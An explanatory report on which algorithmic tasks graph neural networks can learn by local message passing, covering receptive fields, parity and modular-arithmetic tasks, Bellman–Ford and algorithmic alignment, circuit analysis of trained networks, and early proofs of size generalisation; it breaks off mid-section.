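# Which algorithmic tasks local message passing can learn, and why global tasks such as modular arithmetic on graphs resist it

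## How a graph neural network computes, and what "local" and "global" mean

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join some pairs of them, as in road maps, molecules and computer networks. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. It keeps a list of numbers at each node, called the node's state, and updates the states in rounds. In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbours and computes a new state from them. Researchers use GNNs to make predictions about molecules, drug interactions and road traffic, among other things (Jegelka, 2022, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*).

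Researchers have also trained GNNs to carry out textbook algorithms. A GNN can learn to find every node reachable from a given starting point, even on graphs several times larger than any in its training set. The same kind of network tends to fail at deciding whether the number of marked nodes in a graph is odd or even, though this looks easier because a person only has to count. The difference is partly due to how information moves through the graph.

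### The update rule

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, write the computation in what is now the standard form:

$$h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

$$m_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{\!\{(h_v^{(t-1)},\, h_u^{(t-1)},\, w_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big)$$

$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(L)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big)$$

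Here $x_v$ is the starting label of node $v$, $h_v^{(t)}$ is its state after round $t$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $w_{uv}$ is an optional number on an edge, such as the length of a road. The double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeats. In each round, AGG combines everything a node receives from its neighbours into one message, and UPD merges that message with the node's old state. After the last round, $L$, a readout can combine all the states into a single output for the whole graph. Tasks that require an answer at each node don't need a readout.

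The aggregator is typically a sum, mean, minimum or maximum, often applied after a small neural network has transformed each message. Training adjusts the weights inside AGG, UPD and READOUT. All nodes share these weights, so one trained network can run on graphs of any size. Because the aggregator ignores order, renumbering the nodes does not change the result.

In a simple example, five nodes are connected in a row, A–B–C–D–E, with the labels 2, 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights are set so that each node's new state is its old state plus the sum of its neighbours' states.

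| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| After round 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In round 1, node B adds A's 2 and C's 1 to its own 0 and gets 3. In round 2, node C adds B's 3 and D's 4 to its own 1 and gets 8. A readout that sums the final states returns 34.

### How far information travels

If we change the label of E from 3 to 10 and run the two rounds again, C ends at 15 instead of 8, and D and E change as well. A and B still end at 5 and 6, because E is four steps from A and three from B, too far for its label to affect them in two rounds.

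The same holds for every graph and every choice of weights. Before the first round, a node's state depends only on its own label. Suppose that after $t-1$ rounds every node's state depends only on nodes at most $t-1$ steps away. Round $t$ computes a node's new state from its own state and those of its neighbours, so the new state depends only on nodes at most $t$ steps away. After $L$ rounds, a node's state therefore depends only on the part of the graph within $L$ steps, called its receptive field. Changing a label outside the receptive field does not affect the node's state.

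*Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (2026) points out that $r$ rounds do not reveal the edges between two nodes that both lie exactly $r$ steps away. After one round, for example, a node may have the labels and degrees (numbers of neighbours) of two neighbours but no information on whether an edge joins them. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) studies networks that avoid the limits of the receptive field by running a readout inside every layer and feeding the result back to all nodes, so that each state reflects the whole graph. Such a network can express, for instance, that exactly three nodes in the graph have a given property.

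Computer scientists studied the same limit before GNNs existed, in the LOCAL model of distributed computing, which *On the Locality of Some NP-Complete Problems* (2012) traces to a 1987 paper by Linial. In this model, each node is a processor with a unique name. All processors run the same algorithm, and in every round each one exchanges messages with its neighbours and then computes. The model limits neither message size nor computation, and *New Classes of Distributed Time Complexity* (2017) calls the number of rounds the only resource of interest. An algorithm that takes $T$ rounds is therefore just a function from what lies within $T$ steps of a node to that node's output. *Almost Global Problems in the LOCAL Model* (2018) notes that every problem can be solved in as many rounds as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two of its nodes, because by then each node can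 have collected the entire graph.

Jegelka reports a theorem by Loukas that GNNs and LOCAL algorithms of equal depth compute the same things if the GNN's nodes carry unique names and AGG and UPD can compute anything a computer can. Practical GNNs usually meet neither condition, because their states have a fixed number of entries and their nodes often have no names. LOCAL is therefore best treated as an upper bound, since an $L$-round GNN without a global readout can compute only what a LOCAL algorithm can compute in $L$ rounds.

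*Flood and Echo Net* (Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) observes that ordinary message passing usually needs more rounds as the graph grows if each node is to cover the same share of it. A network made of ten separately trained layers can run only ten rounds. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by a researcher in the field, suggests training a single layer and repeating it for as many rounds as the input requires.

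### Training a network to run an algorithm

Most of this work belongs to neural algorithmic reasoning, the field that trains a neural network to carry out a known algorithm. As *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it, the training often uses traces of the algorithm's intermediate states as well as its answers. An intermediate state used as a training target is called a hint. Researchers usually test the network on larger inputs than it was trained on, because a correct algorithm works at every size. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) gives generalisation to larger inputs as one of the field's motives.

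In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) used a design that later experiments followed. Their training set had 100 graphs of each of seven types, including grids, trees and random graphs, and each graph had 20 nodes. They trained the network at every step on the values that the algorithm would hold at that step, then tested it on graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. On the 100-node graphs, a GNN with a maximum aggregator predicted with 99.8 per cent accuracy which nodes the search had reached by its last step.

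A few lines of ordinary code already do these tasks perfectly. The essay in The Gradient accepts this but argues that real problems seldom arrive as tidy graphs. Traffic data, for example, must first be reduced to one number per road, which loses much of the information. A network that has learned the algorithm might work from the raw data. Wittig and colleagues make a more modest case. They use classical algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks learn and whether it carries over to larger inputs, and do not aim to replace existing solvers.

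### Fixed-radius, propagation and global tasks

The simplest tasks have a fixed radius, meaning that the answer at a node depends only on the graph within a set number of steps. For example, if every node sends the number 1 to its neighbors and the aggregator is a sum, each node has its degree after one round, however large the graph is. On the five-node path, this gives 1, 2, 2, 2, 1.

Breadth-first search is a propagation task. It explores a graph outwards from a source node, and in its plainest form each node holds one bit that records whether the search has reached it. The source starts at 1 and all other nodes at 0. In each round a node switches to 1 if any neighbour holds a 1, and it never switches back:

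$$x_v^{(t+1)} = \max\Big(x_v^{(t)},\ \max_{u \in N(v)} x_u^{(t)}\Big)$$

With A as the source, the bits on the five-node path start as 10000 and become 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111 over four rounds. The rule uses only a node and its neighbours, but E's answer depends on a source four steps away, and on a path of $n$ nodes the search needs $n-1$ rounds to reach one end from the other. The Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths works the same way, with distances in place of bits.

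Parity is the standard global task. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives the examples 01010, which has parity 0, and 11010, which has parity 1. On a graph with five nodes, each node can hold one of these bits, and the task is to compute the parity of all five. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, so the output has to depend on every node. *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025) contrasts parity with finding the largest value, where only one node's input has to reach the output.

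In this report, a task is global only if its answer depends on the whole graph and no simple rule that each node repeats can compute it. The largest label in a graph depends on the whole graph, but finding it is a propagation task: if each node keeps the largest value it has received so far, every node in a connected graph ends up with the right answer. No simple rule of this kind is available for parity unless the network has extra help, such as a marked root, names for the nodes or a readout. Distributed computing uses "global" more broadly. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation* (2007) defines a global function as any function of the whole network whose value the nodes have to work out, which includes both the maximum and parity.

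"Local" is also ambiguous. *Best of Two Local Models* (2014) reserves the word, in its strict sense, for distributed algorithms whose number of rounds stays below a constant. Breadth-first search doesn't qualify, because the number of rounds it needs grows with the distance it has to search. Writing on GNNs more often uses "local" to describe what a node does in one round, and breadth-first search is local in that sense because each node uses only information from its neighbors. A claim that GNNs are good at local tasks could therefore mean that they can compute degrees or that they can find paths through mazes, which are very different abilities.

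The number of nodes also doesn't reliably indicate how far information must travel. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, measured the average distance from the source of a breadth-first search to the farthest node in random graphs from a common benchmark. It was 2.6 steps in the smallest graphs, with 16 nodes, and no more than about 4 in graphs with 800 nodes. Breadth-first search on graphs like these is therefore close to a fixed-radius task.

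### Expressible, learnable, size-generalising

Saying that a GNN "can do" a task is similarly ambiguous. A task is expressible if the network can compute it with some setting of its weights, and learnable if training on a feasible number of examples finds such a setting. Size generalisation means that the trained network also stays correct on graphs larger than those in training. Jegelka divides the theory of GNNs in much the same way, into representation, generalisation and extrapolation.

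Proofs about one of these properties often imply little about the others. Much of the theoretical literature concerns expressibility, and Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* that such results typically establish that suitable weights exist, without guaranteeing that ordinary training will find them efficiently. For example, a maximum aggregator directly expresses the one-line search rule above, but that alone does not mean gradient descent, the usual training method, will learn it.

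The gap between fitting the training data and generalising to larger graphs can be just as wide. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 copies of one recurrent GNN on breadth-first search, each from a different random seed, using 6,000 random graphs of at most 16 nodes and a hint at every step. The hardest tests were long chains of dense clusters, with up to 64 clusters and 1,024 nodes. Seventeen copies solved these perfectly. The other six had reproduced every hint on every training graph. They also started correctly on the chains, but after some number of rounds they marked nodes as reached before the search had arrived. One made its first error at step 16 and had marked the entire graph by step 17.

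Node degree, an input that breadth-first search does not need, triggered the failure. In the dense clusters, it lay near the top of the training range, and holding it at a typical value during the test repaired all six copies. Distance alone did not cause the failure, since all 23 copies solved mazes in which the search had to travel about 400 steps. In 99 per cent of the training graphs, the search finished within five steps, so the hints barely constrained what the network did later. The degree trigger is specific to one network design, but the problem is not limited to networks with that input. In one of its training runs, a standard benchmark model without it failed in the same way, starting at step 18 on graphs of 1,600 nodes.

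### Four tasks called modular arithmetic on graphs

The residue of a number mod $m$ is the remainder after dividing it by $m$. For example, 17 mod 5 is 2, because $17 = 3 \times 5 + 2$. Parity is the residue mod 2. The possible residues mod $m$ are the integers from 0 to $m-1$, and *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) pictures arithmetic with them as movement around a cycle, so mod 5, one step on from 4 leads back to 0. This cycle represents the number system and is separate from the input graph. "Modular arithmetic on graphs" can refer to at least four tasks, in which the numbers sit on the nodes or edges of the input graph.

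**(a) Values along a directed acyclic graph.** Edges here have a direction and never form a loop. Some nodes start with a number, and every other node has a formula that computes its value mod $p$ from the values of its parents, the nodes whose edges lead into it. This is a propagation task in the terms used here, because each node can compute its value as soon as its parents have theirs. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, use $p = 23$ with addition, subtraction and multiplication. In their example, one node adds 20 and 2 to get 22, another adds 2 and 6 to get 8, and a later node multiplies these results to get 176, which is 15 mod 23. An output counts as correct only if the value at every node is right. They trained on graphs of up to 32 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 128, but their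 network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and it read the graph as a sequence of symbols.

**(b) The sum of all node labels mod $m$.** The labels 2, 0, 1, 0, 3 on the five-node path add up to 6, so the answer is 2 for $m = 4$ and 0 for $m = 2$. Raising C's label from 1 to 2 changes the answers to 3 and 1. When $m = 2$ and every label is 0 or 1, the answer is the parity of the number of marked nodes. *Computation in anonymous networks* (2013) studies that version in networks of identical nodes, with the marked ones coloured red. The task is global and has one answer for the whole graph.

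**(c) The parity of a count over a hidden selection.** The learner receives examples with their answers and has to work out which items count. In the simplest version, nodes with names carry bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at certain nodes that the learner is not told. If A to E hold 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the hidden selection is A, B and C, the count is 2 and the answer 0; with A and B alone the answer would be 1. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, define a version that needs no names, because it selects degrees instead of nodes. Let $c_d$ be the number of nodes with degree $d$. For a hidden set $S$ of degrees and a hidden bit $b$, the answer is

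$$g_{S,b} = b + \sum_{d \in S} c_d \mod 2$$

The five-node path has two nodes of degree 1 and three of degree 2. With $b = 0$, the answer is 1 if $S$ contains only degree 2, and 0 if it contains only degree 1. The definition allows $n+1$ possible degrees in a graph of $n$ nodes, so there are $2^{n+2}$ combinations of $S$ and $b$, or 128 for five nodes. A small GNN can express each of these functions. One round of message passing and a readout provide the degree counts, and a network with one hidden layer computes the parity from them.

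**(d) Whether equations mod 2 on a graph have a solution.** Each node $v$ has a required bit $\alpha_v$, called its charge. A solution assigns 0 or 1 to every edge so that the bits on each node's edges add up to its charge mod 2. *On bounded depth proofs for Tseitin formulas on the grid; revisited* (2022) gives this definition for what logicians call Tseitin formulas. A triangle with charges 1, 1 and 0 has a solution, with 1 on the edge between the two nodes of charge 1 and 0 on the other two edges. With charges 1, 1 and 1 there is no solution, because adding up the three equations counts every edge twice. The left-hand side is therefore 0 mod 2, while the charges add up to 3, which is 1 mod 2. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) works through the same cancellation on a graph with four nodes and five edges.

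On a connected graph, an even total charge is also enough for a solution to exist, so this special case is equivalent to task (b) with $m = 2$, applied to the charges. The general problem has no such shortcut. *Towards Capturing PTIME with no Counting Construct (but with a Choice Operator)* (2021) considers a version in which each equation fixes the sum mod 2 of three variables, and a variable may occur in any number of equations. An ordinary computer can quickly determine whether a solution exists using Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate variables.

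## Why shortest paths and similar algorithms fit message passing

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. Each node stores the length of the best path found so far, starting from 0 at the source and from a large placeholder everywhere else. In every round, each node adds the length of the connecting edge to each neighbour's distance and keeps the smallest result:

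$$d_v^{(t)} = \min_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \big(d_u^{(t-1)} + w_{uv}\big)$$

The minimum includes $v$ itself, with $w_{vv} = 0$, so a node keeps its old distance unless a neighbour offers a shorter path. A GNN with a minimum aggregator computes

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPD}\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_u^{(t-1)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

where MSG is a small neural network that turns a neighbour's state and the number on the edge into a message. The two formulas match term by term:

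| Bellman–Ford | GNN | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's distance | Neighbour's state | Message passing |
| Edge length | Number on the edge | Input |
| Adding the two | MSG | Training |
| Minimum over neighbours | Aggregator | Design of the network |
| Storing the result | UPD | Training, but it only has to copy |

The only arithmetic left to learn is one addition, which the shared weights then apply to every edge of every graph.

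Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, reduce the network to five adjustable numbers:

$$h_v^{(1)} = \sigma\Big(c\,\min_{u}\ \sigma\big(a_1 x_u + a_2 w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. With $a_1 = a_2 = c = 1$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 0$, this is exactly one round of Bellman–Ford. Setting $a_1 = a_2 = 2$ and $c = \tfrac12$ works equally well, so many parameter settings are correct. Nerem and colleagues also prove that a few tiny training graphs can be enough to force the network into one of these settings.

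The example graph for running the algorithm has a source S and three other nodes, A, B and C. The edge lengths are 4 for S–A, 1 for S–B, 2 for A–B, 1 for A–C and 5 for B–C. The placeholder is 100.

| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, A receives $1 + 2 = 3$ from B, which replaces its old value of 4. In the same round, C receives $4 + 1 = 5$ from A and $1 + 5 = 6$ from B, and keeps the smaller value, 5. In round 3, C receives $3 + 1 = 4$ from A and lowers its value to 4, the length of the path S–B–A–C. After $t$ rounds, each node holds the length of the shortest path from S with at most $t$ edges.

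All of this requires the source node to be marked. Wittig and colleagues prove that a standard GNN cannot otherwise approximate shortest-path lengths. In their experiments on random 64-node graphs, a standard network had an error score of 0.97, compared with 0.0035 for a network that could distinguish the source from other nodes.

### Reachability, PageRank and the knapsack problem

Reachability needs even less learning: with a maximum aggregator, MSG and UPD only have to copy bits.

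PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, uses an average instead. Wittig and colleagues use a truncated version, which stops after a fixed number of rounds. Node $v$'s score after round $t$ is

$$p_v^{(t)} = \xi \cdot \frac{\sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{uv}\, p_u^{(t-1)}}{\sum_{u \in N(v)} w_{uv}} + (1-\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the fraction is the weighted average of the neighbours' previous scores. A mean aggregator supplies this average, and UPD only has to multiply it by $\xi$ and add $1-\xi$. However, Wittig and colleagues start every score at 1, and in that case the formula changes nothing, because the average of ones is one. Ordinary PageRank divides each neighbour's score by the neighbour's own degree, so that a page with many links passes little along each. That version fits message passing too, but it needs a sum aggregator, and either the network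 must learn the division or the input must supply it.

PageRank also differs from Bellman–Ford in how many rounds it needs. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\xi$, whatever the size of the graph. With the common choice $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring the error below 1 per cent of its starting value. No fixed number of rounds is enough for Bellman–Ford on every graph, because shortest paths with more edges need more rounds.

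Some problems become shortest-path problems only after they are represented as a different graph. In the 0-1 knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit $S$. Wittig and colleagues build a graph in which node $(i, j)$ means that the first $i$ items have been considered and the packed items weigh $j$. Each node $(i-1, j)$ has an edge of length 0 to $(i, j)$ for leaving out item $i$, and an edge to $(i, j + s_i)$ for packing it, where $s_i$ is the item's weight. The length of the packing edge is the negative of the item's value, so the length of the shortest path through all the items is the negative of the best total value.

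Suppose the weight limit is 3 and three items have weights 1, 2 and 2 and values 2, 3 and 4. The shortest path runs from $(0,0)$ through $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ to $(3,3)$, along edges of length $-2$, 0 and $-4$. Its total length is $-6$, so the best choice is the first and third items, with a value of 6. The GNN needs about one round per item, but ordinary code has to build the graph first, which grows with the weight limit. A limit of a billion would require billions of nodes.

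### Algorithmic alignment

Most of these examples are cases of dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller versions of it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, proposed a general account of why GNNs learn such algorithms well. They prove that a plain neural network, which takes all its inputs at once and has no graph structure, can represent anything a GNN can on inputs of bounded size. In practice it often generalises much worse, so expressibility does not explain the GNN's advantage.

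In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, each input described 25 treasures, and the task was to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable. A plain network got 9 per cent of the test cases right. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the same kind of network got every case right, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

Their definition of algorithmic alignment treats a network as a set of $n$ modules, such as the small networks inside a GNN. Suppose that the whole network would compute a target $g$ if the functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ took the place of its modules. Let $C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of training examples that a module needs to learn $f_i$ to within an error of $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of inputs. The network aligns with $g$ at level $M$ if

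$$n \cdot \max_i\, C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

$M$ is small, and alignment is good, when the network has few modules and even the hardest is easy to learn. For shortest paths, each module of a GNN has to learn one simple update, whereas a plain network has to learn the whole loop as a single function.

Xu and colleagues then prove that $M$ examples are enough to learn $g$, with error and failure rate larger than $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ by at most constant factors. The proof makes three assumptions:

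- Slightly different training inputs lead to only slightly different learned functions.
- No learned function magnifies differences between its inputs by more than a fixed factor.
- The modules train one after another, and each has the correct intermediate results as its targets.

The third assumption is the most restrictive. It resembles training with hints, but in end-to-end training all modules change at once and the training data may include only final answers. Xu and colleagues leave end-to-end training to future work. The constant factors can also be large, because the proof allows the error to grow at every module. If each module doubles the incoming error and adds $\epsilon$ of its own, the error after seven modules is $127\epsilon$.

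The theorem does not cover graphs larger than those in training either, because it assumes that test and training inputs come from the same distribution. It also does not prove that a poorly aligned network needs more data, because it gives only an upper bound on the amount needed. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, describe the advantage in sample size as provable in the "NTK regime", a theoretical setting in which networks are extremely wide.

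Xu and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten monsters. A trainer has to defeat a particular monster and may fight others on the way, each stronger than the last. Each fight adds the distance travelled multiplied by the difference in level to a total, and the network has to predict the lowest possible total. This is a shortest-path problem in which the network must also learn the edge lengths. After training on 200,000 games, a GNN with seven rounds reached 95 per cent accuracy and one with four rounds reached 94 per cent, while networks with fewer than four rounds did worse.

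The network succeeded with four rounds of message passing, although Bellman–Ford would have needed seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a faster algorithm, which searches from both ends of the path at once and joins the two halves. This may be right, but accuracy alone cannot establish which algorithm a network runs.

They also predicted that GNNs would fail at subset sum, which asks whether some of a set of numbers add up to 0. They argued that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known, and that dynamic programming cannot solve it. GNNs did fail, while a network built to try every subset reached 98 per cent accuracy. But the knapsack problem is also NP-hard, and it can be turned into a shortest-path problem on a large enough graph. The same approach works for subset sum with whole numbers, using one node for each possible running total. The GNNs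 in the experiment received only the six numbers, so whether an algorithm aligns with a GNN depends partly on the input graph.

### Why the aggregator matters beyond the training range

The GNNs in the monster game used a sum, although the shortest-path rule calls for a minimum. This did little harm because every test game had as many monsters as the training games. A network can get an approximate minimum out of a sum if it learns the right curves on either side of it:

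$$\min(x_1, \dots, x_k) \approx -\log\big(e^{-x_1} + \dots + e^{-x_k}\big)$$

For candidate distances of 3 and 4, this gives 2.69, fairly close to 3. For fifty candidates that all equal 3, it gives $-0.91$. Multiplying the distances by a large number before taking exponentials, and dividing the result by that number afterwards, reduces the error. But the network still has to learn an exponential and a logarithm, and on larger graphs it has to compute them correctly for sums that did not appear in training.

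*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) hypothesizes that a GNN extrapolates well when the small networks inside it only have to learn linear functions. With a minimum aggregator, the function to learn is $d_u + w_{uv}$, which is linear, so the network can extend it correctly to distances longer than any in training. With a sum aggregator, the network has to learn non-linear functions, and a good fit inside the training range does not guarantee a good fit outside it. The paper acknowledges that someone has to choose the right non-linear operation in advance, which often requires knowledge of the problem. For shortest paths, that means knowing that the algorithm takes a minimum.

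A minimum also stays within the range of its inputs, while the sum of fifty distances may be ten times larger than anything the network received in training. A maximum has the same advantage and can replace a minimum, because $\min(a, b) = -\max(-a, -b)$ and the network can learn to flip the signs.

### Imitating an algorithm one step at a time

In 2019, Veličković and colleagues compared aggregators in networks trained to imitate each step of an algorithm with one round of message passing. One network learned breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford together. At each step, it predicted which nodes the search had reached, each node's distance from the source, and each node's predecessor, which is the neighbour just before it on the shortest path. It also predicted whether the algorithm had finished.

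In separate runs, they trained networks on Prim's algorithm, which connects all nodes with edges of the smallest possible total length. It starts from one node and at each step adds the node joined to the current tree by the shortest edge.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on 20-node graphs, measured at the last step for reachability and predecessors.

| Aggregator | Reached, 100 nodes | Predecessor, 20 nodes | Predecessor, 100 nodes | Prim's next node, 20 nodes | Prim's next node, 100 nodes |
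|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 99.8 | 96.8 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 41.4 |
| Mean | 21.4 | 93.2 | 43.9 | 90.6 | 20.6 |
| Sum | 98.6 | 80.5 | 37.3 | 48.1 | 31.6 |

On 20-node graphs, the mean was nearly as good as the maximum at predicting predecessors and slightly better at predicting the next node in Prim's algorithm. On 100-node graphs, the maximum was clearly better at both. The sum network's messages grew so large on the bigger graphs that its average squared error on distances became infinite. The mean network collapsed on reachability when it had to learn breadth-first search and shortest paths together. Veličković and colleagues report that it used most of its capacity for shortest paths, and they note that every GNN they tested could learn breadth-first search on its own.

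Even with maximum aggregation, accuracy in predicting predecessors fell to 67.7 per cent on graphs of 1,500 nodes. Training on the intermediate steps and on reachability as a second task both helped. At 100 nodes, accuracy was 88.8 per cent with both, 78.8 per cent without the intermediate steps, and 81.1 per cent without reachability.

Prim's algorithm only partly fits message passing. A node can find its shortest edge to the tree from its neighbours' messages, but choosing the next node requires comparing candidates across the whole graph. Consistent with this, on 100-node graphs the maximum network chose the correct next node only 41 per cent of the time, but predicted with 90 per cent accuracy which edge joins each node to the tree.

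### Looking inside a trained network

A network with high accuracy may have learned Bellman–Ford or only something that gives similar answers. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by searching trained GNNs for circuits, small sets of connections between neurons that carry out a computation. The method runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy. For shortest paths, the copy has all edge lengths set to 0 and the starting values of the source and the other nodes swapped. The method then estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two outputs, and assembles the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

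They first trained a GNN with a minimum aggregator to run two rounds of Bellman–Ford, following the set-up of Nerem and colleagues. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200. During training, a penalty on the size of the weights discouraged unnecessary connections.

The circuit contained ten of the network's 18,240 connections, the smallest number possible according to the analysis of Nerem and colleagues. Each of the two rounds uses five connections. Two bring the neighbour's distance and the edge length into one neuron, which adds them. A third passes the sum to the aggregator, and two more carry the minimum through UPD.

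When He and colleagues removed every connection except the circuit's ten, the relative error was 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing only those ten raised the error to about 21,871. That last figure somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the measure divides by the network's output and becomes huge when that output is close to 0. Even so, the two tests together are strong evidence that these ten connections perform the network's computation.

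The full network did well on the larger test graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the ten connections in the final circuit did not work on their own until about 3,000. In between, the network used a larger circuit, which the penalty gradually trimmed.

A second experiment had a less reassuring result. He and colleagues trained a network on shortest paths and reachability together, as Veličković and colleagues had done, and it classified every node in the test set correctly. But its circuit contained no separate breadth-first search. The network computed the reachability output from its internal distance value $z$:

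$$-0.2927\,z + 2.6463$$

A node counts as reached if the result is positive, that is, when $z$ is below about 9.04. This works as long as reachable nodes have small distances and unreachable ones keep the large placeholder. A reachable node at the end of a sufficiently long edge would be misclassified as unreachable. The test set did not reveal this shortcut, even though it was much more varied than the training set.

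He and colleagues also examined a network they had trained on seven graph algorithms at once, mostly from CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms. The circuits for Bellman–Ford, Prim's algorithm and Dijkstra's algorithm, another shortest-path method, overlapped considerably, and all three algorithms use edge lengths. Shared circuits might explain why training on related tasks helped in the 2019 experiments. However, this network was less accurate and less sparse, and its circuits had far more connections, so they do not show how the algorithms work step by step, as the ten connections for Bellman–Ford did.

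### High scores without the expected algorithm

The Bellman–Ford circuit emerged under favourable conditions: a minimum aggregator, a penalty on unnecessary parameters, carefully chosen training graphs and only two rounds. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) studied a more common design, the graph attention network, which aggregates messages by a weighted average and computes the attention weights from the states and edges. They calculated parameters that make such a network run a given algorithm exactly, a technique they call neural compilation. The compiled version of Bellman–Ford needs only about 500 parameters and four numbers per node: the distance, whether the search has reached the node, its predecessor and its name. They then compared compiled networks with trained ones.

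Over at least 128 training runs, the trained networks averaged 94.8 per cent on breadth-first search and 86.6 per cent on Bellman–Ford, on graphs larger than those in training. Their internal behaviour matched the algorithms much less closely. They predicted the algorithm's intermediate steps accurately only near the beginning, and their attention slightly resembled that of the compiled networks at first, then diverged. Across runs, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between a network's accuracy and how closely it followed the algorithm.

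Hints did not help here either. Networks trained without them averaged 98.7 per cent on breadth-first search and 90.1 per cent on Bellman–Ford, higher than the averages with hints, although some of the runs with hints used different training settings. In the 2019 results, by contrast, removing the intermediate steps lowered accuracy on shortest paths. The two studies used different aggregators and benchmarks, so the value of hints may depend on the network.

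These networks may not follow Bellman–Ford partly because their design has no natural place for its addition. A standard graph attention network uses edge lengths to weight each neighbour but does not include them in the message itself. When Saldyt and Kambhampati added edge lengths to the node updates, average accuracy rose from 86.6 to 90.7 per cent. In networks with only four numbers per node, the average over 1,024 runs rose from 39 to 74 per cent. This supports the idea behind algorithmic alignment, since the task became easier to learn when the network had a direct way to do the addition. The smaller gain in larger networks also suggests that they can find other ways to score well.

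A trained network that does not match the compiled network may still have learned a valid algorithm. It might run a different one, such as the search from both ends, or store the same information in a form that its outputs do not show. Saldyt and Kambhampati raise the second possibility for breadth-first search. Their comparison shows only that these networks work differently from the compiled versions.

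Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, did much worse, averaging 11.8 per cent accuracy. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspected that this was because each of its steps depends on the one before, while breadth-first search can update many nodes at once. To rule out simpler explanations, they rewrote the hints for breadth-first search to cover one neighbour at a time, making them as long as those for depth-first search. Accuracy on breadth-first search stayed at 92.9 per cent. When they simplified the hints for depth-first search, its accuracy was still only 11.7 per cent.

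They also trained some compiled networks further, starting from weights that already implemented the algorithm exactly. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training examples. Some runs stayed at or close to full accuracy, but average accuracy in two sets of runs fell to about 81 and 82 per cent.

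## Proofs that a rule learned on small graphs holds on large ones

Testing on larger graphs can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, because a test covers only some of infinitely many graphs, while a proof could cover them all. The network that He and colleagues trained on shortest paths and reachability classified every test node correctly, even though the shortcut it learned would fail on a long enough edge.

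In 2025, Nerem and colleagues gave the first proof that a rule for shortest paths learned on small graphs holds on large ones. Two groups built on this work in 2026. Wittig and colleagues extended it to many algorithms, and Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues trained on the individual instructions of an algorithm instead of on graphs and answers.

### Counting the weights that Bellman–Ford needs

Nerem and colleagues consider a network with a minimum aggregator that has to learn $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford from a few small graphs. The network has $L \ge K$ rounds of its own, and each of its message and update modules has $m$ layers. Training minimises

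$$\text{average error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero weights})$$

where $\eta$ is the price of one weight.

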